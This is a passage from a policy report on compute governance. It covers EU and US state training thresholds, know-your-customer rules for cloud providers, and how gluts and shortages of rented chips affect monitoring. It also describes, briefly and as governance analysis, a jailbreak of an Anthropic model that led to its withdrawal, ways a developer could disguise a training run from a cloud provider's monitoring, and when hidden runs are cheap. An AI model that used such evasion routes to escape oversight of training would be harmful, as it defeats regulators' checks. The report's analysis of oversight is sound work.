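An $8 million price difference determines whether a developer can reach the EU threshold only if its compute budget is between about $12 million and $20 million. Some startups and university consortia may be in that range, but a company that can also pay for the staff, data and experiments behind a competitive model will usually have more to spend on compute.

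Availability may be a bigger obstacle. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a few thousand well-connected chips for three months, and in December 2026 buyers were struggling to find half that many. Only those who can sign one of the largest leases can reach the state threshold.

EU law also places more duties on startups than the state laws do. A startup that crosses 10^26 FLOP with less than $500 million in revenue has to give the states little more than a basic model description and incident reports. The EU has no revenue test, so a startup that crosses 10^25 FLOP has all the systemic-risk duties unless it persuades the Commission that its model is safe. If a glut of large clusters let more companies train at this scale, the Commission would therefore do most of the extra supervision.

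The number of models above each threshold should rise in either a compute glut or a shortage. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Even the low ends of these ranges would mean a lot of work for regulators who planned for a handful of companies.

### The cycle against the trend

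The swing between glut and shortage can change the cost of a training run by a factor of about two to five, depending on which prices one compares. The H100's rental price rose about 1.7-fold between October 2025 and mid-2026, and the B200's rose about 2.6-fold between April and November. The H100's average rental price in late 2023 was nearly four times its later low, or almost five times if one uses the $8 figure from popular accounts.

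Capability gets cheaper much faster than that. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That is about 47 per cent every quarter, according to Roodman (2026) in *The plunging price of thought*. At that rate, progress offsets a doubling of rents in about three months and a fivefold rise in less than eight.

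This is the cost of running finished models, but the thresholds concern training. At the low end of the range Barnett cites for training, the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* thinks the post's figures are too high but 3-fold is too low. Even at 3-fold, a doubling of rents delays a developer on a fixed budget by less than eight months in reaching a given capability.

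The cost of a fixed number of operations falls far more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. These rates suggest that each operation gets roughly 30 per cent cheaper a year. A doubling of rents would undo about two years of that decline.

Over a year or two, the rental market affects who can afford 10^25 FLOP more than the long-run trend does. It has much less effect on what a model just below 10^25 FLOP can do, which depends mostly on algorithms. Those capabilities matter more for safety than who can afford the compute, and a regulator who watches only rents will miss changes in them.

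### DeepSeek-V3 and the reward for efficiency

Scarcity could still weaken thresholds by pushing developers to get more from each operation. The usual example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to its technical report, training took 2.79 million GPU-hours on H800s. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek estimated the training cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments.

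DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, a word or piece of a word. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by that estimate training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the state threshold.

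In DeepSeek's own tests, its model beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, although Meta had used nearly twelve times as much compute. A regulator relying on a 10^25 FLOP threshold alone would have examined Meta's model but not DeepSeek's.

It is less clear that scarcity was the cause. DeepSeek's engineers did design around the slow links, for instance by scheduling calculations so that chips kept working while data moved between them. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster than the usual 16-bit arithmetic. But developers with plenty of chips, such as Google, were also building models that use only some of their parameters at a time. Developers have a reason to improve efficiency whether or not chips are scarce, because they can use the savings to build a larger model.

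The shortage DeepSeek faced also differed from a rise in rents. Outside China, H100 rents were falling in late 2024, and one-year contracts cost about $2 an hour per chip. At the efficiency of its actual run, a run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost DeepSeek about $16 million at its assumed rent, which it could probably have afforded with the backing of a successful hedge fund. But on the 2,048 chips it used, the larger run would have taken five and a half months, while the actual run took less than two.

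The case suggests that developers who cannot get more chips may produce very capable models below a threshold. That could happen in a severe shortage, when there are no chips to rent at any price. The case is weak evidence that a 70 per cent rise in rents would have the same effect.

### Post-training and inference

Developers now get much of their progress from post-training, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Post-training can take little compute. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons step by step, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and is trained to favour the successful ones. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, the company put the cost at $294,000, for about 147,000 GPU-hours. That was 5 per cent of the GPU-hours used to train V3. R1 came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time on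 mathematics and coding tests.

Larger developers have made the same shift. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because extra post-training brought better returns than a bigger initial run. Ranking the two models by total training compute, the measure a compute threshold uses, would put them in the wrong order.

The state laws count a developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards 10^26 FLOP. They are less clear about a company that modifies someone else's model. They define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", so a small firm that adds reinforcement learning to another company's model would probably not qualify. The European Commission treats such a firm as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If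 another company had made R1 from V3, it would have used far less than that.

None of these laws counts compute used for inference, such as having a model attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. A shortage helps the regulator here because high compute rents make the extra attempts expensive.

The trend is again much larger than the cycle. In January 2025, a model that scored 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, an equally good model cost 0.04 cents a question, according to Roodman and Bye, so the earlier price of one answer would buy 750. If rents doubled and the seller passed on the whole increase, it would still buy 375.

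### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, used several of these points to argue against compute thresholds in general in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger older ones, and techniques applied after training improve a model without adding much to its compute count. Nobody has shown that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP in particular. If governments do use thresholds, Hooker recommends that they adjust the number over time and combine it with other measures of risk.

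Heim and Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection. They argued that tests of the model itself should then decide what the developer has to do. They chose compute because it tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it. Capability tests measure danger better, but nobody can run them before the model exists.

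The EU's law is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend. The threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute than the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3. The Commission also concedes in its guidelines that training compute is an imperfect proxy, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*. Hooker's objection applies more strongly to the state laws, which give no agency the power to designate a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

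More recent proposals would replace the fixed number. Kumar and Manning find that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but coverage would depend on the market. When cheap compute allows the leading developers to train bigger models, the threshold rises and smaller developers' models fall below it, even though they are no less dangerous than before.

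*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models, using a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research and development. This avoids arguments about which operations count as training, but it has the same weakness as New York's dollar test, because a company can do far more with the same budget when compute is cheap to rent.

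By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions in SB 53 still fit the technology and send the legislature any recommended changes. Under the statute, the department must consider how early a developer can know that the law will apply to it and whether outsiders can verify this. Both criteria favour a threshold set in operations over one set in dollars, since a developer can plan the size of a training run long before it knows what the chips will cost.

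## Know-your-customer rules for US cloud providers

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule puts duties on the company that rents out the chips, whereas a training threshold puts them on the developer. How much the rental company loses by refusing a customer depends on demand, so market conditions probably affect KYC rules more than thresholds. A detailed research proposal appeared in 2023 and a draft regulation in 2024, but the United States has still not adopted a general KYC rule for cloud providers.

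### The Egan and Heim scheme

Egan and Heim would apply full checks only to customers whose compute use reaches a threshold in FLOP. They suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold. In a comment to the Commerce Department later that year, Heim and Egan supported an initial threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure in the 2023 executive order. They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, since better algorithms might require lowering it and better protection against AI's risks might justify raising it.

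The provider would count chip-hours, which include trial runs as well as the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer uses two to four times as much compute in total as goes into the finished model. A customer could therefore reach 10^26 FLOP while training a model with 2.5 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold in the state laws.

For each customer at this level, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors and board members. It would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it, and check these details against government registries. The customer would have to explain in general terms what it would use the compute for. If the customer planned to sublet any of the compute, the provider might have to investigate the subtenants too. The provider would keep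 monitoring customers after the sale, because one that claimed to be running a finished model might start using the chips in a way that looks like training.

The provider would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a high-risk profile. Possible warning signs include unexplained funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than today's most advanced models need. Another is being on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US technology.

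A provider would have to cut off any customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks. Egan and Heim would also bar providers from selling above-threshold compute to companies on the Entity List without a licence, and let the government order a provider to stop serving a customer who broke the rules. They opposed a ban on all Chinese customers because they thought it would reduce US companies' market share and encourage China to build its own capacity.

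Providers would record every decision to grant or deny compute above the threshold, which would give a regulator data on refusals that price indices don't include.

Customers below the threshold would face few checks. To watch for suspicious patterns among them, Heim and Egan later proposed that providers tell the government every six months how much compute they sell to each region. Providers would also share information with each other about customers approaching the threshold. They could use private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. Competitors who exchange customer information may break antitrust law, so the government would first have to explain what it allows.

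### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would cover far more customers. The bureau, which is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, drafted the rule to apply to every foreign customer who rents computing infrastructure from a US provider, including those on free trials and those who never use an AI chip. The rule's main aim was to stop foreign hackers from renting US servers anonymously. Its identity checks came from an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021.

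Providers would collect a name, address, payment source, email address, phone number and IP address from every customer to determine which were foreign. They would verify the identities of foreign customers and any foreign beneficial owners, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last active. Each provider could design its own procedures, but would have to decide in advance what to do when a check failed, such as refusing the account or monitoring it more closely, and tell Commerce every year how often checks had failed.

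The 2023 executive order on AI added a second duty. A provider would have 15 days to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the finished model from theft. Commerce planned to define "large" separately, possibly with a compute threshold. A provider could not avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate, because the draft counts deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

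The industry objections that Commerce discusses date from 2021, before the plan included AI training. Most of the companies and groups that responded expected substantial costs, and some thought skilled attackers would get around the checks. Commerce also wanted the power to restrict accounts for particular foreign countries or people, and critics warned this would drive foreign customers to foreign clouds. Several respondents wanted the rules to be consistent with European and Californian data protection law.

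Commerce made several concessions in the draft. Providers would not have to verify national identification numbers, and those with a good enough programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. The draft also leaves out foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies, which is a large gap because a subsidiary with its own data centre abroad could rent out the same chips without the checks.

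Estimates of the rule's annual cost to the whole industry run from about $270,000, if it affects 25 companies, to $172 million, if it affects 1,837. Checking one account would take about 20 minutes and cost $39, which is trivial for a large order but nearly a day's rent for a single H100 at $1.70 an hour. Egan and Heim avoid this problem by exempting small customers.

As far as the public record shows, the draft never became a binding rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. In January 2025, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the original basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on a separate 2021 order.

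### The Remote Access Security Act

Export controls traditionally apply when a chip crosses a border, but a foreign customer can remotely use a chip that stays in a US data centre. The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate this remote access if it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The bill contains no KYC duty, but it would extend export penalties to companies that illegally provide remote access, and its definition covers both negligent and deliberate access. Providers would have a good reason to find out who their customers are, because they could be liable for serving the wrong foreign customer.

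The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August (PolicySoup, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*). A Senate version had gone to the same committee in December 2025 (wtfvote.us, *Remote Access Security Act*). IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a milder House bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily.

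Meanwhile, Commerce has acted through export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attaches KYC duties to some licences for chips going to China. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) reports that the department issued a rule in November to block remote access by Chinese AI companies and other restricted organisations.

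### What a refusal costs

Suppose a customer wants 1,000 H100s for 90 days, or 2.16 million GPU-hours, and fails an identity check. If the provider refuses the order, its loss is:

loss = chips × idle hours × (rent per hour − electricity saved per hour)

In the glut case, the rent is $1.70 and the chips stay idle for the full 90 days. In the shortage case, the rent is $2.88 and another customer rents the chips at the same price after a week. Each chip, with its share of the server, draws 1.25 kilowatts, the figure implied by Sastry and colleagues' estimate for a 20,000-chip cluster. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the provider saves 10 cents an hour on each idle chip. It pays for the building and the chips either way, so those costs don't affect the comparison.

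| | Glut | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per GPU-hour | $1.70 | $2.88 |
| Idle time after a refusal | 90 days | 7 days |
| Rent lost | $3.67 million | $0.48 million |
| Electricity saved | $0.22 million | $0.02 million |
| **Net loss from refusing** | **$3.46 million** | **$0.47 million** |
| Maximum fine under the 2024 draft | $7.3 million | $12.4 million |
| Chance of a fine above which refusing pays | 47% | 4% |

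Refusing a customer costs about seven times as much in the glut, even though each GPU-hour earns less. The difference comes almost entirely from how long the chips sit idle. A provider that could find a new customer within 12 days in the glut would lose no more than the provider in the shortage. But a provider with a waiting list can check the next customer while the previous one is still using the chips, so its loss may be close to zero.

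The last two rows show how this affects enforcement. Under the 2024 draft, the maximum civil fine for an order of this size would be twice the value of the transaction. A provider that cares only about money and expects the maximum fine will refuse the customer if the chance of a fine is above 4 per cent in the shortage or 47 per cent in the glut. A fine based on the rent also falls when rents fall, which is when providers are more tempted to accept the customer.

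Real providers risk more than the fine. The draft includes prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilful violations, and a cloud company might also lose its reputation or its supply of chips. These risks would lower both percentages, but the gap between them would remain. To keep the same deterrence, a regulator would have to inspect more often when rents fall.

The shortage case also assumes that the doubtful customer pays the same rent as everyone else. If that customer offered $4.26 an hour, 48 per cent more than the next customer in the queue, the order would be worth as much to the provider as it is in the glut. A customer refused by every careful provider might well pay that much.

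At 40 per cent utilisation, an order of this size provides about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3 per cent of the 10^26 threshold. The provider would therefore not have to check this customer under the Egan and Heim scheme, but the 2024 draft would require a check if the customer was foreign.

In the split market of December 2026, providers have the most reason to accept small customers without careful checks, and the Egan and Heim scheme mostly exempts those customers. The customers it covers need tens of thousands of connected chips, which are reportedly still scarce, so a provider loses less by refusing one of them.

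### Evidence from car tests and banks

The model assumes that businesses become less strict when being strict loses them customers. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined this in New York State, where private garages carry out the required emissions tests on cars. They analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby were more likely to pass a car, and more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

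A cloud provider that checks its customers for the government is in a similar position to a garage that carries out official car inspections. Both earn their money from their customers and can lose them to competitors, while the public bears most of the harm if the checks are too lenient.

But the effect is likely to be weaker in cloud computing, for several reasons. New York restricted the price of a test, so garages could not easily compete by charging less, whereas a cloud company with idle chips can cut its prices before it relaxes its checks. Many motorists want a lenient test because repairs are expensive, while most cloud customers can prove who they are and gain little from a lenient check. A large cloud company also has much more to lose from a scandal than a local garage.

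The study also measured how many competitors there were, not how busy they were, and these can move in opposite directions, as they did in 2026. The car tests suggest that new sellers entering during a chip shortage could weaken screening, which the simple model does not account for.

The history of banks' checks on customers is mostly about enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, although customers also became more evasive. Penalties evidently mattered a great deal, but this history does not isolate the effect of competition.

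Strict checks also became expensive for financial institutions. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, more than 200 times Commerce's highest estimate of the cloud rule's cost. The figures are not directly comparable because banks have far more customers and duties, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an effective cloud rule would take more than 20 minutes of a manager's time per account.

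### Resale and the missing user

An identity check is useful only if the customer who passes it is the one who uses the chips. This is less likely in a glut, because more AI companies sublet their spare servers through brokers and online marketplaces. The cloud company may not know that the subtenant exists, even if it checked the AI company thoroughly.

Resale also makes the provider's usage records less informative. The provider still knows how many hours each chip ran, but it attributes all of those hours to its direct customer. An AI company with ten subtenants therefore looks like one very large user, and a developer that sublets from several AI companies may not appear in any provider's records.

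The Commerce Department recognized part of this problem in its 2024 draft rule, which treats US resellers as providers with their own duty to check customers. US providers would also have to require their foreign resellers to check customers, and end the relationship within 30 days of learning that a reseller had failed to correct a problem. The department could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because only the providers have that information.

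A US startup that sublets its spare servers would probably count as a reseller under the draft. Commerce estimated that setting up an identity programme would take a manager 80 hours and cost $9,440, though a reseller could adopt its supplier's programme by agreement. A company that sublets servers for only a few months may not realise that it has legally become a cloud provider.

Tenants also resell compute during shortages, as some did in spring 2026, and subletting can be just as attractive then as in a glut. In a shortage, a tenant that had leased 1,000 H100s at $1.70 an hour each could sublet them at $2.88 and make about $2.5 million in 90 days. In a glut, a tenant committed to paying $2.88 could sublet at $1.70 and recover $3.7 million of its $6.2 million 90-day bill.

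A tenant subletting its chips can choose among several applicants in a shortage, but in a glut it may have to accept the only one. The cloud company should also be more tolerant of subletting in a glut. When chips are scarce, it has a reason to forbid subletting because it could rent the chips out itself at the higher price. When they are plentiful, subletting helps a struggling tenant pay its bills, so the cloud company has a reason not to ask who is using the chips.

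### A legal duty on every seller

A KYC law would remove some of the competitive pressure to relax customer checks. If every provider has to make the same checks, no law-abiding provider can attract customers by asking for less paperwork or by accepting people its competitors refuse.

Even under the law, a provider in the glut example that refuses an order loses $3.46 million, because it has no other customer for the idle chips. The loss is the same whether or not a competitor would have taken the order. Providers would therefore still be tempted to break the rule, and the government has to counter that temptation with inspections and penalties. Egan and Heim recommend rewards for employees who report violations, and fines large enough to prevent the kind of non-compliance that banks got away with until 1985.

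A US law would also leave foreign providers free to serve customers whom US companies refuse. This is a bigger problem in a glut, when foreign providers also have spare servers, than in a shortage, when they may have none. Egan and Heim therefore want other countries to adopt the same checks, with an international body to set standards as the Financial Action Task Force does for banks. The United States could ultimately press countries to do so by threatening to withhold chips, which should work best when chips are scarce.

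## The 2026 shortage and the monitoring of a few large compute owners

Compute monitoring can in principle cover companies that train models on their own chips, which customer checks miss. A shortage should make monitoring easier if it leaves most chips with a few big owners. Ownership was highly concentrated going into 2026, but probably not because of scarcity. The US government also influenced AI companies that year without monitoring any chips.

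### Owners, tenants and landlords

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about a quarter and Meta a tenth. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, converting other chips into H100s by comparing their peak speeds. The estimates rely on company accounts and analysts' figures and leave out chips smuggled into China.

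The big five increased their share of compute while rents were falling. If gluts spread ownership and shortages concentrate it, their share should have fallen. They could pay for chips with profits from their other businesses, regardless of rents. Epoch AI's ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, so they don't show whether the 2026 shortage concentrated ownership further.

Barnett's warning about the untracked remainder applies even in a market this concentrated, because reports from five companies would leave out 29 per cent of the compute. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so that share comes to 5.8 million. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,500 H100s for 90 days, so the chips outside the big five could support almost 180 such runs at once, if their owners had them in large enough clusters.

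Several of the companies that train the most advanced models rent compute from others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading laboratories used in December 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* identifies the laboratories' main suppliers.

| Laboratory | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
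| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The five laboratories together probably used less than half of the compute then in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the rest. Epoch AI calculates that if they started with 20 per cent of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would have 40 per cent after two and a half years. A regulator could then learn a lot from these two tenants, whether there was a glut or a shortage.

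By autumn 2026, cloud providers had little compute left to rent. *Hyperscalers Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reported that Amazon's cloud division said it was sold out into 2028. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reported that supply of Nvidia's products could fall about $100 billion short of demand in the following year.

Tenants secured capacity by signing long contracts. Anthropic has promised at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and owes the money whether or not it uses the chips (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts its total commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, with some contracts lasting 20 years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a total of roughly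 $800 billion from the same prospectus, presumably because it counts more kinds of obligation.

Long contracts make monitoring easier. If rents collapsed next year, Anthropic would still be tied to the same three clouds, and each would still have its records. The SpaceX deal is much less binding because it has a 90-day notice period, although Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month until 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

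Anthropic rents computing power from large cloud companies that also compete with it. It warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", and it is now arranging data centres of its own. According to Forlini, outside partners will provide the sites and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion over five years. When a laboratory moves its workloads off the big clouds, the companies best placed to keep independent records of those workloads can no longer do so. The new partners will know how much power the chips draw but may not know what the chips are computing.

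### Where governments have chips to monitor

A government can most easily impose monitoring on data centres in its own territory. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, tried to find out which countries have data centres. In October 2023 they checked the websites and customer interfaces of six cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They listed every cloud region, a group of connected data centres sold under one place name, and noted which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent there.

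They found 187 regions in 39 countries and territories. Only 101 of these regions, in 30 of the countries and territories, offered any of the chips. Of those 101, China had 27, the United States had 22, and the rest of the world had 52.

The newest chips were much rarer. Eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. Outside the United States and China, 15 countries and territories had the A100, Nvidia's flagship from 2020. Another 13 had nothing newer than the V100 from 2017. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors use "Compute North" for places with chips suited to training and "Compute South" for places whose chips are better suited to running finished models. Most countries are in the "Compute Desert", with no public cloud chips.

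The census is three years old and counts regions, so a region with a few hundred chips has the same weight as one with tens of thousands. It leaves out Google's own AI chips and all private clusters. The researchers interviewed ten experts, three of them from hyperscalers. One thought that any powerful chips reaching China unofficially were probably going into private clusters. None of the ten would or could say how many chips any region has, which a monitoring scheme would have to find out first.

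In a glut, more countries could afford to host older chips. That would give their governments some control over how people use finished models, but hardly any over the training of the most advanced ones.

### What a provider can see without reading the data

Heim and colleagues argue that a cloud company can work out both the size and type of a large workload, mostly by combining its billing records with basic technical data on hardware use.

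A big training run should be recognisable from such data because it keeps thousands of linked chips busy for weeks, whereas the load on chips serving a finished model rises and falls with the number of users.

Measuring the amount of compute is hard because billing records give only an upper limit. Suppose a customer rents 30,000 H100s for 90 days, or 64.8 million GPU-hours. At their full 16-bit speed, the chips would perform 2.3 × 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform 9.2 × 10^25, just below the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. The run would cross the threshold only if utilisation were above 43 per cent, so the provider has to measure utilisation. It also has to know whether the chips used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, since an H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast.

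None of this shows what the customer trained the model on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues accept that a provider can't currently verify such details without access to the customer's code and data. They hope confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of the chip, will eventually let customers prove specific facts while keeping everything else secret.

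They also list deliberate evasion as an unsolved problem. A customer might disguise a training run by slowing it down, adding pauses or mixing it with other work. Ordinary changes in how developers train models also make monitoring harder. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, which a cloud company can mistake for serving customers. The more developers rely on reinforcement learning, the less a monitor can learn from the type of workload, whatever chips cost.

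One provider may also see only part of the work. Anthropic has built software that distributes its workloads among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD at several cloud providers. A single training run probably stays in one place, but the total counted under the state laws includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which may happen elsewhere. In that case, somebody would have to add up the providers' records to get the total.

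The biggest gap is companies' use of their own chips. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI, and Meta has no cloud division. Together they keep roughly 4.8 million H100-equivalents for themselves, almost a quarter of the world's total. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to internal use. Each company would then be keeping records on itself, so a regulator would need inspections or outside auditors to check its reports.

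### What a hidden training run costs

No government has run such a scheme through a full market cycle, so any comparison between a glut and a shortage relies on reasoning from prices and quantities.

In a shortage, an owner of H100s that secretly uses 70 million GPU-hours for a run of 10^26 FLOP loses the $202 million it could have earned by renting the chips out at $2.88 an hour. An AI laboratory might lose more. Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about two dollars of revenue for every dollar of compute. In a glut, if the chips would otherwise sit idle, the owner pays only for electricity. At 10 cents per GPU-hour, that is $7 million, nearly 30 times less than the rent lost in the shortage.

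The difference matters for a small owner. A neocloud with 50,000 H100s would have to take about two-thirds of them away from paying customers for three months, and its customers and lenders would surely notice.

Even in a severe shortage, the largest laboratories could fit in the undeclared run without turning away many customers. The run needs less than 2 per cent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used about half its compute that year for research and training. A long contract can make the run cheaper. If a tenant owes its minimum payment anyway and has unused capacity, an extra run adds little or nothing to the bill. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave whenever they like, so it could have unused capacity even if chips were scarce for everyone else.

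Hidden training runs may be easier to detect in a glut, provided the regulator can get electricity readings for each cluster. Idle chips draw far less power than busy ones, so if an owner reports 30,000 idle chips but uses enough electricity to run them, the regulator has reason to investigate. In a shortage nearly every chip is busy, and the regulator cannot use electricity readings to tell a secret training run from ordinary work, although the secret run would be more expensive than in a glut.

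Chips should be harder to track in a glut. Neoclouds that fail will sell their hardware, perhaps in small lots, so a register of owners will need constant updating. A register of users would go out of date even faster. If Anthropic gives up the 50,000 H200s it rents from SpaceX, the owner will stay the same, but dozens of tenants could replace one known tenant.

### The June withdrawal of two Anthropic models

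In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. The case appears to support the idea that concentration helps the state, since officials had to deal with only one company and got it to comply in a day.

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards, that could help with cyberattacks. Amazon told Anthropic about it, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June, Fortune (2026) reported. The next day, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down. When that failed, the Commerce Department sent a letter putting both models under export controls.

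The letter barred access by any foreign national, in the United States or abroad. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

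Commerce had earlier restricted chip sales by sending an individual company a letter saying that it now needed a licence. This time it used such a letter to restrict access to an AI model, which Rozenshtein calls the first time the government had enforced export controls on such access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this was lawful, because users only send prompts and receive answers, and the export rules have treated cloud computing as a service they do not cover.

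The government's leverage came from its legal authority over an American company that kept its models on servers it controlled. No account mentions a threat to Anthropic's chips or any use of its cloud records. Anthropic would have had to obey just as quickly if it had owned a million idle GPUs. If it had published Fable's weights, the numbers that make up the model, the government could not have recalled them with a letter. Officials would then have had to go to the companies whose chips were running the copies, and the number of those companies would have mattered a great deal.

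Compute played a part through Amazon, which is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. Amazon's staff found the flaw by testing the model, which does not require billing or workload data. Two days after the shutdown, Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or because the White House asked.

The episode led to broader control over models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, describes a de facto licensing system whose rules the administration had not released, so it was unclear even which models the system covered. The Center for American Progress points out that the executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. If a government can hold back the models of developers it already knows about, it needs compute monitoring mainly to find other developers.

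### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

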